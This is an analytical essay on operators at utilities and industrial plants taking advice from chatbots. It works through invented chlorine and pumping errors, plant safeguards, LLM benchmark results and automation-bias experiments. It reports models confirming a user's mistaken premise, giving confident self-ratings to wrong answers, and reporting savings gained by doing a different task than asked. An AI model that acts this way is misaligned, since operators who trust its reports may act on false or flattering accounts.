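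Even investigators can find it hard to tell from a command whether the sender was attacking the system or made an honest mistake. The Oldsmar case, which did not involve AI, is an example. The local sheriff first attributed the change to a "bad actor". Two years later, the FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. The former city manager said an employee had probably done it. Water-ISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, had suggested early on that an authorised user might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the trailing zeros. No one has publicly settled the question.

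### A constructed example: the chlorine dose

The following example is constructed. A water plant treats 2.0 million gallons a day, and its operator wants a chlorine dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). A US gallon of water weighs 8.34 pounds, and 1 mg/L is about one part per million by weight, so a dose of 1 mg/L takes 8.34 pounds of chlorine for every million gallons. The plant needs

2.0 × 2.0 × 8.34 = 33.4 pounds a day.

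The operator asks a chatbot to do the calculation and pastes in a line from the daily report, which lists the flow in both million gallons (2.0) and megalitres (7.57). The model uses 7.57 but keeps the factor of 8.34, which is correct only for million gallons:

7.57 × 2.0 × 8.34 = 126 pounds a day.

The model has chosen the right formula and multiplied correctly, so the answer looks correct. But the plant is still treating 2.0 million gallons, and 126 pounds in that much water is a dose of 126 ÷ (2.0 × 8.34), or about 7.6 mg/L, nearly four times what the operator intended.

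The operator enters 126 pounds a day on the control screen, and the login, workstation and network route are all in order. The remaining safeguard, if the plant has one, is a feed limit, a rule in the controller that converts the entry into a dose and refuses anything too high. Wypior's *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices. Part 9* recommends restricting entries to a valid range at the operator's screen and then checking them again in the PLC. At this flow, a limit of 5 mg/L allows at most 83.4 pounds a day, so the controller would refuse the entry. It would accept the entry if the limit were 10 mg/L, which allows 166.8 pounds.

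| Operator's entry | True dose | Limit of 5 mg/L | Limit of 10 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.4 lb a day (correct) | 2.0 mg/L | Accepted | Accepted |
| 126 lb a day (flow taken in megalitres) | 7.6 mg/L | Refused | Accepted |
| 8.8 lb a day (opposite mistake) | 0.5 mg/L | Accepted | Accepted |

Even a careful engineer could set a limit that allows 10 mg/L. Suppose that the plant can treat up to 4.0 million gallons a day, and the engineer wants to cap the dose at 5 mg/L. At full flow, that is 5 × 4.0 × 8.34 = 166.8 pounds a day, which the engineer programs as a fixed maximum. When the plant treats only half as much water, the same 166.8 pounds permits a dose of 10 mg/L. The limit is right at full flow, but like the checks in Taukoor and colleagues' test, it fails because it doesn't take account of a current reading, in this case the flow.

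The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. The model treats the 2.0 as megalitres, converts it to 0.53 million gallons and recommends 8.8 pounds a day. Too little chlorine can leave harmful organisms alive in the water, and an upper limit will not catch this mistake, so the plant would need a lower limit as well. An analyser that measures chlorine downstream would probably raise an alarm in either case, but only after some water had received the wrong dose.

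Security standards do not consistently cover such limits. Wypior's version comes from a list of secure coding practices. The 2019 edition of IEC 62443's component requirements also calls for devices to validate their inputs, but as a defence against malformed or malicious data. It does not address human errors such as entering a valid number outside the expected range. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from the Greek standards body, lists a modification to that clause, so this may change.

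### What the other safeguards catch

The fourth premise is that no other safeguard reliably examines the advice. Several might, including one security measure that inspects a model's answers directly. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that utilities log access to AI services and inspect prompts and outputs to help prevent data loss. The log could show that an operator asked a chatbot about a pump at 3 a.m., and the inspection might stop someone uploading a confidential drawing. Neither would reveal that 2.1 metres was a poor choice, and a utility cannot easily inspect what an employee types into a personal phone.

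Interlocks block commands that would take the process past a limit somebody thought to set. An interlock could keep a heater off in a tank that is already too hot, whatever the operator had been told. Interlocks do not stop bad ideas that break no programmed rule, such as the ten-centimetre gap between the second pump's starting and stopping levels.

Change management requires someone to assess a change before anyone makes it. An overview of IEC 62443 from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, gives the aim as preventing changes whose impact is unknown or harmful. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest putting AI recommendations through the same process. This works well for new procedures, equipment and permanent settings, because a reviewer may have days to notice that one pump level is too close to another. But a utility cannot practically open a change request every time an operator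 adjusts a set point within its permitted range. A plant may change its chlorine feed daily, so the entry of 126 pounds would probably be treated as routine.

Licensed operators are themselves a safeguard. An operator who entered 33 pounds yesterday would probably question a figure of 126 today. Experience helps less with an unfamiliar alarm or a newly built plant, when operators have the most reason to ask a chatbot. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking it independently, can weaken this safeguard further.

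A second person who repeats the calculation from the flow meter reading will catch the chlorine mistake. Only reading the model's working won't reveal it, because the formula and multiplication are correct. Many night shifts have no second person to ask. IEC 62443 includes dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process, but only at the highest of its four security levels.

Reviewers can also check the wrong part of an answer. Misra and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the action because a model may identify a fault correctly and still recommend a response that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect measurement or comes too late. In the pumping scene, heavy inflow may well have caused the alarm. An operator who confirmed this from the rain gauge and therefore trusted the rest of the answer would still have set the second pump to start too soon.

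The safeguards catch more errors together than any one of them does alone. If, for illustration, three safeguards each caught 70% of errors independently, only about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would get past all three. But their independence is doubtful, because the engineer who programmed the limit, the operator and the reviewer may all be unaware of the same fact, such as a valve that someone left partly open. In that case, all three safeguards fail together.

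The fourth premise is therefore false as a general statement about plants. It is much more plausible when one person, working alone, makes a routine change within the permitted limits. Much control-room work is of this kind, including the decision in the pumping scene.

### Three harder cases

#### Controller code from a chatbot

An engineer might ask a chatbot for a few lines of controller logic and paste them into the PLC's programming software. In some ways, this is easier to guard against than advice about an alarm. The engineer can test the code on a simulator, a colleague can read it, and change management is designed to review new control logic. Security software that compares a controller's program with an approved copy would also flag the difference until someone approved the new version.

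Once a person accepts code written by a model, the code runs on every cycle of the controller, including in conditions that nobody tested. This stretches the idea of advisory use, because the model's output then operates the equipment directly, without the person deciding again. The code may also change an interlock, and a mistake there would remove a protection against other people's mistakes.

#### A summary that omits a warning

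A supervisor asks a model to summarise forty log entries for the incoming shift. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out an entry recording that the guard is off pump 2 and nobody should start it. The next operator starts pump 2 from the correct screen, as usual.

In this invented case, the model recommended nothing, so there is no advice to compare with a rule and no odd number to notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. Review by a second person would help only if that person read the original log. A physical lock on the pump's power supply would prevent the start more dependably, because it works even if no one has read the log entry.

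#### A read-only assistant on site

Fu and Gabriel built a gas-plant assistant that runs on site and is read-only, so it would satisfy most network security requirements. They still warn that a wrong explanation of what caused a shutdown can mislead the people responding to it.

Their first prototype had this weakness. It used an image-interpreting model to reconstruct the control logic from a printout of nearly 7,000 pages. The results for individual pages looked plausible, but across the whole document only about half of the connections it reported were correct. Later stages did not recheck these connections, so the errors carried through to every explanation. Fu and Gabriel therefore abandoned this approach. They learned from controls engineers that the control system's engineering software could export the logic directly, and the deployed assistant uses that export.

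A security review that checked only what the tool could connect to would not have favoured the second design over the first, because the two differed in where their information came from. The deployed assistant also displays the retrieved logic, which the language model cannot alter, next to the model's explanation, so an engineer can compare the two. Errors are still possible because the control logic shows only which conditions could have caused a shutdown. Finding out which one did requires measurements from the event and an engineer's judgement.

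### Manuals, spreadsheets and consultants

Operators took bad advice before chatbots existed. A manual may be out of date, a spreadsheet may contain a wrong formula and a consultant may misjudge a plant, and OT security checks none of them. A mistaken colleague on the telephone may leave less of a record than a chatbot, which usually keeps a transcript. Language models did not create this gap, and an argument that blamed them for it would apply equally to these other sources.

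Chatbots change how errors come to light. Everyone with the same edition of a manual reads the same instruction, so when one operator finds a mistake, the publisher can correct it for all of them. A spreadsheet with the chlorine mistake would recommend 126 pounds every time someone entered that day's figures, but an engineer can find the faulty cell and fix it permanently. A chatbot may handle the units correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, partly because it generates text with some randomness. A successful test on Monday is therefore weaker evidence about Tuesday's answer than the same test would be for a spreadsheet.

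A consultant can also be held responsible for a report that carries their name. Bochman argues that when an AI recommendation causes a failure, the utility bears all the risk under current frameworks, and that insurers did not write their existing policies with generative AI in mind. A consultant would also normally ask for the pump's stop level before recommending a start level. Chatbots can ask such questions too, but the one in the scene did not.

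Operators who use a manual also have to apply its general advice to their particular site. A manual might say that lowering the second pump's start level can relieve a high wet well, but leave the operator to choose the figure, which gives the operator a reason to look up the stop level. A chatbot's answer already looks specific to this station on this night, so the operator can easily skip the step that would have drawn on local knowledge. The chatbot can respond to any question within seconds, at any hour, whereas a consultant's report may take weeks and pass several readers before anyone acts on it.

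The speed also has benefits. An operator alone at 3 a.m. may have no consultant to call and no time to search a manual, and without the chatbot might have to guess. A model might also spot a unit error in somebody else's spreadsheet. If its answers are right more often than the advice or mental arithmetic they replace, a plant could become safer even though no security control checks them. The four premises, even as corrected, show only that some wrong answers will get through. How much that matters depends on how often the models are wrong about this kind of work and whether an operator would notice the mistakes.

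## How language models go wrong on operating tasks

The chatbot's advice in the pumping scene would have suited many stations, but not that one. Language models go wrong in other ways too, and different checks catch different errors. An operator can catch a made-up alarm code by looking it up, but checking each item in the model's answer won't reveal a missing step. The table lists seven kinds of error that matter in operations, with an invented example of each.

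| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | The model explains alarm code H-27, which the pump's manual does not contain. |
| Arithmetic or unit error | It converts 500 gallons a minute to 315 litres a second instead of 31.5. |
| Breach of a physical limit | It plans a reservoir release larger than the outlet can pass. |
| Generic advice that is wrong for this plant | It suggests starting the second pump at 2.1 metres when that pump stops at 2.0. |
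| Outdated procedure | It quotes a dosing limit from a standard that the regulator has replaced. |
| Omission | It lists the steps for restarting a pump but leaves out opening the discharge valve. |
| Agreement with a mistaken premise | The operator writes that the level sensor has failed, and the model explains how to override it. The sensor is working. |

One answer can contain several of these errors. Researchers have tested models for most of them, though usually on simulated plants or exam-style questions.

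### Choosing generator outputs

Grid operators must decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading the network. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. In a simple made-up example, a town needs 120 megawatts (MW). Generator A can produce up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and generator B up to 100 MW at $50. Ignoring losses, the cheapest plan takes 100 MW from A and 20 MW from B and costs $3,000 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 80 MW, B has to supply the other 40 MW and the cost rises to $3,600 an hour.

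A plan with 80 MW from A and 30 MW from B supplies only 110 MW to a town that needs 120 MW. Otherwise it looks even better, since it costs only $3,100 and keeps both generators and the line within their limits.

A real grid has many buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and power has to balance at every one. The flow on each line depends on the voltages at the buses. Specialised software solves the equations that relate them by repeated approximation.

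In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to six open-weight models without any such software. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used standard test grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses, put worked examples in the prompt and compared the answers with a conventional solver's. Each experiment had 1,000 problems.

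The models satisfied about 55–60% of the constraints, but this figure is misleading. On the two smaller grids, before any extra training, they kept generators and voltages within limits at least 98% of the time but balanced the power at only 0.1% to 12% of the buses. Balance checks made up about 40% of the total, so a model that respected every limit and balanced no bus would still have scored about 60%. The question states the limits, and a model can meet them by choosing any number within the range. To balance the power, the numbers must be consistent with each other, and those in the plan with 80 and 30 MW are not.

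Training the models on solved problems improved the format of their answers and brought the numbers closer to the solver's, but the score stayed at 55–60%. Rewarding them for feasible answers had mixed results. The share of buses one model balanced rose from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-bus grid but fell from 3.9% to 1.4% on the 14-bus grid.

Bernier and colleagues call the models state of the art, but they were much smaller than the leading commercial models of the time. The study is therefore better evidence about small models that a utility might run on its own server than about commercial chatbots.

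In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) tested stronger models on an easier problem. In January 2026, they gave 50 cases on a three-bus grid to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Again without tools, the models only had to work out how much power one generator must supply to two loads, with no costs to minimise.

Gemini did best when the question was an ordinary paragraph. It came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of cases, but missed by more than 20% in 22% of them. On a 450 MW load, a 5% error is 22.5 MW. Chen and colleagues wanted an error below 1% from anything used as a solver, and Gemini achieved that in 10% of cases. Claude came within 5% in 38% of cases, however the question was worded. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by more than 20% in at least 90% of cases.

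Changing the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. When the question was written as an ordinary paragraph, 54% of Gemini's answers were within 5% of the correct value. That share fell to 16% when the prompt gave a numbered procedure and asked for every step to be shown. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 new cases, the result reversed, with the numbered procedure scoring 53% and the ordinary paragraph 18%. An operator who relied on the first test to choose a prompt would have picked the less accurate one for the second.

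Many commercial chatbots can now write and run code, which should prevent much of this. *AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* describes a study of water-network optimisation in which an agent that wrote code was the most accurate and reasoning in words lacked numerical precision. Code would not necessarily have prevented the chlorine mistake, however, because a program that uses the wrong unit still gives a wrong answer.

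### Giving the model a solver

A model with a solver still has to decide what to calculate. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) connected four newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to grid software from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They tested the models on a synthetic 200-bus network that represents part of Illinois.

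One task was to test the loss of single power lines and identify the most critical ones. All four models found that losing the line to a nuclear plant would raise costs by 21.6%. A more serious kind of outage leaves no way to run the generators within the network's limits and could lead to a blackout. Three models found one such outage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found none, and all four missed a second one.

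The models missed the second outage because they searched too little, not because they miscalculated. The grid has 246 lines and transformers, and the models stopped after 7 to 18 of the 20 rounds allowed, probably without going far enough down their lists of heavily loaded lines. Konjicija and Peleš expect that a broader search would have found the outage. They also blame the prompt, which mentioned cost before infeasibility, so the models gave cost priority. A power engineer would worry about the blackout first, regardless of the prompt's word order. The resulting report can be accurate throughout and still omit the most important outage.

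In another task, the models had to cut costs by adjusting generator outputs that were already optimal. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly reported no savings. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%, but got them by changing which generators were running, which was a different task. Someone comparing only the savings would have picked one of the two wrong answers.

Each model attempted each task once, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance. Konjicija and Peleš call their results very preliminary but encouraging overall.

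### Diagnosing faults and choosing a repair

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) used the most recent models in any of these tests, and it tested them on fault diagnosis. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received a summary of 52 measurements from a simulated chemical plant and had to decide whether the plant was running normally or had one of five faults. They averaged 64.7% over 150 runs. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that Kim had trained on other runs of the same simulation, scored 83.3%, which only one of the seven models matched.

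The main test used a low setting for reasoning effort. A higher setting raised the accuracy of four of the models by 5.2 points on average, which would not close the gap.

Kim then gave the models the statistical tool's diagnosis along with the measurements. Their average rose to 77.4%, still below what the tool achieved alone. The most common failure was keeping a wrong answer, which happened in 140 of the 295 cases where the model had been wrong and the tool was right. In the 99 cases where the model had been right and the tool was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer 15 times.

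The averages combine models that erred in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all the tool's correct suggestions but kept only a quarter of its own correct diagnoses when the tool disagreed. In one run it twice correctly judged the plant to be normal, then switched to the fault the tool wrongly suggested. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave up a correct diagnosis but accepted no corrections. Telling the models not to defer automatically to either source reduced harmful switches from 15 to 6 but raised missed corrections from 140 to 161.

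People often put a diagnosis into the question ("the sensor is playing up again, how do I bypass it?"), and a model with Sonnet 5's habit could confirm it even if it is wrong. Kim's results are relevant here, although the suggestions in that test came from a diagnostic tool, not from the user. Kim also cites earlier studies of conversation in which assistants adopted a user's stated preference and sometimes admitted mistakes they had not made.

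*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of what to do after a diagnosis, using 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 alarm rules from engineers. Most concern building equipment such as air handlers, chillers and boilers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 29 models, at 73.6%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within a point of it. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a small sample of the questions.

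That comparison favours the models, and it deserves some weight. An operator with unfamiliar equipment might do better with a good chatbot than without one. But practitioners normally work on equipment they know, and a written test removes much of the advantage this familiarity gives them.

The accuracy of three models also fell by between 8.6% and 10.2% when De Silva and colleagues removed the description of the equipment from the questions. On a harder version of the questions with ten possible answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% overall but less than 35% on pumps and cooling towers, which are among the machines a water utility is most likely to ask about.

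### Water engineering and changing standards

The broadest test for water is a set of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten commercial models scored between 74% and 80% on it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and DeepSeek-R1 led, GPT-5 came fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last. Testing in Chinese may have helped the Chinese models.

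The ten models averaged 83% on power systems but only 70% on industry standards. Using a larger model also helped less with standards. The commercial models beat a group of smaller open models by 23 points in hydraulics but by only 9 in standards. Hu and colleagues attribute the weakness to frequent revisions, which a model's training data may not include. This is reasonable, but the 70% does not measure how often models quote outdated rules, because a model can get a question about a current standard wrong for other reasons.

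The models' confidence ratings were little help in spotting errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to rate its answers from 1 to 5, it gave its correct answers an average of 4.64 and its incorrect ones 4.15. GLM-4-32B, a smaller model, rated its answers 5 on 81% of the questions and got about a quarter of those wrong.

Other tests for the water sector are less closely related to daily operations. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) draws its questions from the abstracts of 100 papers published between March and June 2026, so the answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data. A model could understand all 100 abstracts and still recommend the wrong air supply for a particular tank.

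*HydroAgent* (2026) treats frontier language models as still behind human experts at calibrating the hydrologic models that inform reservoir releases and flood warnings. An expert needs hours to days to calibrate such a model to one river gauge, and what the expert learns about one basin applies only loosely to the next.

### Procedures and realistic operation

There is less evidence on written procedures. The closest source is a review of plans for restoring infrastructure after a cyber incident, *Large Language Models for Recovery Plan Generation in Internet-Connected Critical Infrastructures* (2026). It warns that a model may invent equipment, much as the failed drawing extraction at the gas plant produced false connections. It also warns that a model may get wrong what has to happen before a step is safe. For example, a plan might restart a controller without first making sure that a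 safety function will stay online. Giving the model the plant's own documents helps, but a correct document can still lead to a wrong plan if the equipment list is out of date.

These warnings describe what can go wrong but don't include error rates. The review found no benchmarks for recovery tasks such as choosing a safe restoration order or spotting a missing prerequisite. It found more conceptual discussion than field deployment in the energy sector.

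Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), published from 2023 to March 2026. Most buildings are not critical infrastructure, but their operators also work with sensors, set points and incomplete documentation. Of the 66 studies, 32 were about building energy modelling. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in operation. Neubauer and colleagues rated three studies as suitable for near-term adoption and the other 63 as research only.

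A high benchmark score may not carry over to other types of equipment. In one study, training GPT-3.5 on examples of faults in air handlers raised its accuracy from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The trained model also worked on data from other air handlers, but chillers and other types of equipment required separate training.

The review recommends near-term trials of language models in limited, supervised uses, including answering operators' questions from documents. Its low readiness ratings partly reflect how slowly the field tests and publishes, so they are a better measure of the available evidence than of what the newest models can do. The individual tests have the same problem to varying degrees.

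| Test | Strongest models included | Compared with | Later tests of stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernier and colleagues, optimal power flow | Qwen 2.5 32B, QwQ 32B | Conventional solver | On related grid problems, not this test |
| Chen and colleagues, three-bus power flow | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Conventional solver | On grid studies with a solver attached |
| Konjicija and Peleš, grid planning | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Each other; known outages | None known |
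| De Silva and colleagues, repair actions | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nine practitioners | On fault diagnosis, by Kim |
| Kim, fault diagnosis | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | Statistical tool | None known |
| Hu and colleagues, water engineering | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Answer key | None known on these questions |

### Average scores and rare emergencies

Newer models will probably beat many of these scores. That would help with routine work, but a model with a higher average score can still do worse in emergencies. Suppose a test has 980 routine questions and 20 about emergencies. Model A answers 90% of each kind correctly, so it scores 90% overall. Model B answers 95% of the routine questions correctly but only 4 of the 20 emergency questions. It still scores 93.5% overall, so a utility that chose by the average would buy model B.

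The example is invented, but De Silva and colleagues found something similar when they reversed the comparisons in their alarm conditions, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F". The original repair no longer made sense, so the right answer became "none of the above". Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the best average, still chose the original repair 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested on this version chose the right answer on more than 24% of the questions. The models seem to have responded to the rule's familiar wording without accounting for the reversed comparison. This habit would do the most harm when an emergency resembles a common fault in most respects but differs in one reading.

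The wording of a question also affects whether a model answers it correctly. In the same study, no model answered more than 51.5% of the ten-option questions correctly in both their original and reworded forms. An operator under pressure will not phrase a question as carefully as a researcher does.

The power-flow study included a mild emergency, a grid with one line disconnected. The model that had learned to balance 24.6% of buses on the intact 30-bus grid balanced 17.8% on the damaged one. Both figures are too low to be useful, but the model did worse in the situation where an operator would need a correct answer more.

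Testing a model separately on emergencies is hard because there are few real examples. A model that fails one emergency in ten still has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing a test of 20 emergencies. Simulators can supply more cases, but only of emergencies that people have anticipated.

Test designers can stop good routine answers from making up for dangerous ones. The ADMITBench framework, by Misra and colleagues, gives no overall score to a recommendation that fails any essential check, including those on evidence, authority and physical consequences. When the evidence is poor, the framework accepts "hold" and "verify" as valid actions, as well as escalation. A model that has misread an emergency can still pass by telling the operator to check the sensor and call an engineer. Most multiple-choice tests have no such option, so a lucky guess scores higher than a sensible admission of doubt.

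## Overreliance, loss of skill and operator training

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national energy laboratory, calls human oversight crucial to using these models safely in grid control rooms. But oversight helps only if the person in charge notices the mistakes, and experiments on older kinds of automated advice show that people often miss them.

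### Relying too much or too little

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person does neither. The operator in the pumping scene relied too much on the suggestion to lower the second pump's start level. The same answer listed a partly blocked discharge pipe as a possible cause. If the pipe was blocked and the operator never checked it, the operator also relied too little on that part of the answer.

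A good result is weak evidence that an operator relied on the model appropriately. An operator who copies a correct answer without checking it gets the right outcome, but would have copied a wrong answer just as readily. A supervisor therefore cannot conclude from a year without incidents that staff are checking the model's answers.

Operators can rely on a model appropriately without checking everything it produces. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, published in *Psychological Science*, describes an experiment in which 24 people judged whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, sometimes with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Someone who would be right only 80% of the time alone, and who cannot tell when the aid is wrong, does best by always following it. Checking is worthwhile for a chlorine dose, however,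 because the operator can do it in two minutes and a wrong dose is far worse than the lost time.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the operator enters 126 pounds of chlorine because the chatbot calculated it. An error of omission is missing something because the advice left it out, as when the incoming shift starts pump 2 because the summary did not mention the missing guard.

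### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran the experiment closest to the pumping scene. They trained 56 engineering students to operate a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which its designers built to resemble control-room work. When an alarm came on, a student had to identify the fault, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. The students also had to log a reading every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

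The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked alone. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had an aid that also listed what to do, and the fourth had an aid that carried out the steps itself once the student agreed. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly, and students who used it ordered the correct repair almost every time, while those working alone did so 91% of the time. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students using it followed. Thirteen of the 14 students working alone identified the same fault correctly.

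The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid that only named the fault misled six people, the one that also listed actions misled seven, and the one that also carried them out misled five. With 14 people in each group, these differences mean little, but the result doesn't support the idea that an assistant is safe because it only explains and never recommends. However, Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, in which wrong information impaired decisions whether or not the aid recommended a response, but more so when it did.

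Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped part of the check. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but had spent less time on each one than the students who caught the mistake. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A checklist that asks "Did you verify the advice?" would not detect it, because all eleven could honestly answer yes.

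Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had found the same pattern with 88 students on the same simulator. Eleven followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, although five of them had looked at everything they needed to check it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they had looked at.

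People also checked less when checking took more effort. In the 2012 experiment, students with an aid made 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to try an action on the system to tell two possible faults apart. The drop was small, and the volunteers knew that someone was watching. In the pumping scene, the operator could read the level in the well at a glance but would have had to open another screen to find the level at which the second pump stops.

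#### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two forms of bias directly. People worked through several faults in a process-control simulation with an aid that diagnosed each one correctly. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. Both groups became less accurate, but accuracy fell much more in the group given the wrong diagnosis.

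Omissions by a chatbot are not necessarily the milder problem, because they can be hard to notice. People in the second group could see that the aid had gone silent, so they knew they had to work out the fault themselves. A shift summary that leaves out one warning from forty log entries looks complete, so operators may not know to check for it.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low. This may work for an aid that calculates a reliable probability, but it is less promising for language models that rate their own answers. In the water-engineering test by Hu and colleagues, such ratings were little help in spotting errors.

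#### Ignoring the aid

People in a simulator can also rely too little on an aid. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies. One of the four groups had an AI system that suggested what to do, on the same display as the written procedures.

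Several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions. Many preferred the written procedures and turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Some tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Others used the AI but skipped crucial steps and failed to fix the problem. Amazu and colleagues report these observations without counts, so it is unclear how common each behaviour was.

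The detail about time matters most for advisory use, because people who turn to an aid when they are short of time also have little time to check it.

All these experiments have the same limits. Almost all the participants in the simulators were students with a few hours' training. Working operators know their plant far better, and bad advice can have real consequences for them. But the students met their first wrong diagnosis after 5 to 20 correct ones, whereas an operator might have had hundreds of good answers from a chatbot before a bad one. It isn't clear that a longer run of good answers makes people more likely to follow a bad one. Reichenbach and colleagues compared students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses with those who had seen 20, and found no significant difference in how many followed the wrong one.

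### Checking AI suggestions in other work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the largest of these experiments outside control rooms, in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The finding on effort agrees with the simulator studies. The finding on attitude may also apply to utilities, since employees who volunteer for a chatbot trial tend to be those who like chatbots.

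Much of the automation bias that researchers have measured may arise because the participants were people paid to label data, who have little reason to care whether an answer is right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when the participants were experts doing a realistic version of their own job.

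This is the best reason to expect licensed operators to do better than the students did, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The pilots in the icing study were experts too, and they followed wrong advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Motivation also doesn't give an operator more time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on how language models handle claims about cause and effect, cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military which found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot to attend to. Control room operators are in that position when several alarms sound during a night shift.

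The aids in the simulators gave a short diagnosis from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot writes several fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that this fluency makes the advice seem more credible. That seems likely, but an explanation can also expose a mistake. An operator who reads "flow: 7.57 million gallons" in the chatbot's working may well notice that the figure is in megalitres. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the operator reads the working or skips to the number.

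The general pattern applies to the control room. People check less when checking takes effort, and some look at the evidence without taking it in. The percentages do not transfer, because the students' situation was quite unlike a utility's. For example, 18 of 42 students (43%) followed one wrong diagnosis, but that is not a sound basis for putting 43% into a utility's risk assessment.

### When a more accurate model prevents little harm

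Some invented numbers show how model accuracy and human checking combine. Suppose that a utility's staff consult a chatbot about operating decisions 2,000 times a year and that 2% of its answers contain an error that would be unsafe to act on. Staff miss 30% of these errors. Later barriers, such as feed limits, interlocks and colleagues, fail to stop 10% of the mistakes that reach them. The number of unsafe actions a year is

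consultations × error rate × share of errors missed × share passing later barriers

= 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 1.2.

The utility then switches to a model that makes an unsafe error in only 0.5% of its answers. Staff now receive ten answers with such errors a year in total instead of forty, so they get used to good answers and stop checking closely. Suppose they miss 80% of the ten errors.

| | First model | More accurate model |
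|---|---|---|
| Consultations a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that staff miss | 12 | 8 |
| Unsafe actions after later barriers | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The model has become four times as accurate, but the harm has fallen by only a third. If staff also consult the better model 50% more often, or 3,000 times a year, the harm returns to its original figure of 1.2.

Growing carelessness can do more harm when staff were careful to begin with. If they missed 30% of errors at first, carelessness alone cannot cancel a fourfold gain in accuracy, because they would have to miss 120%. If they missed 20% at first, the old model led to 0.8 unsafe actions a year, and missing 80% of the new model's errors would lead to the same number.

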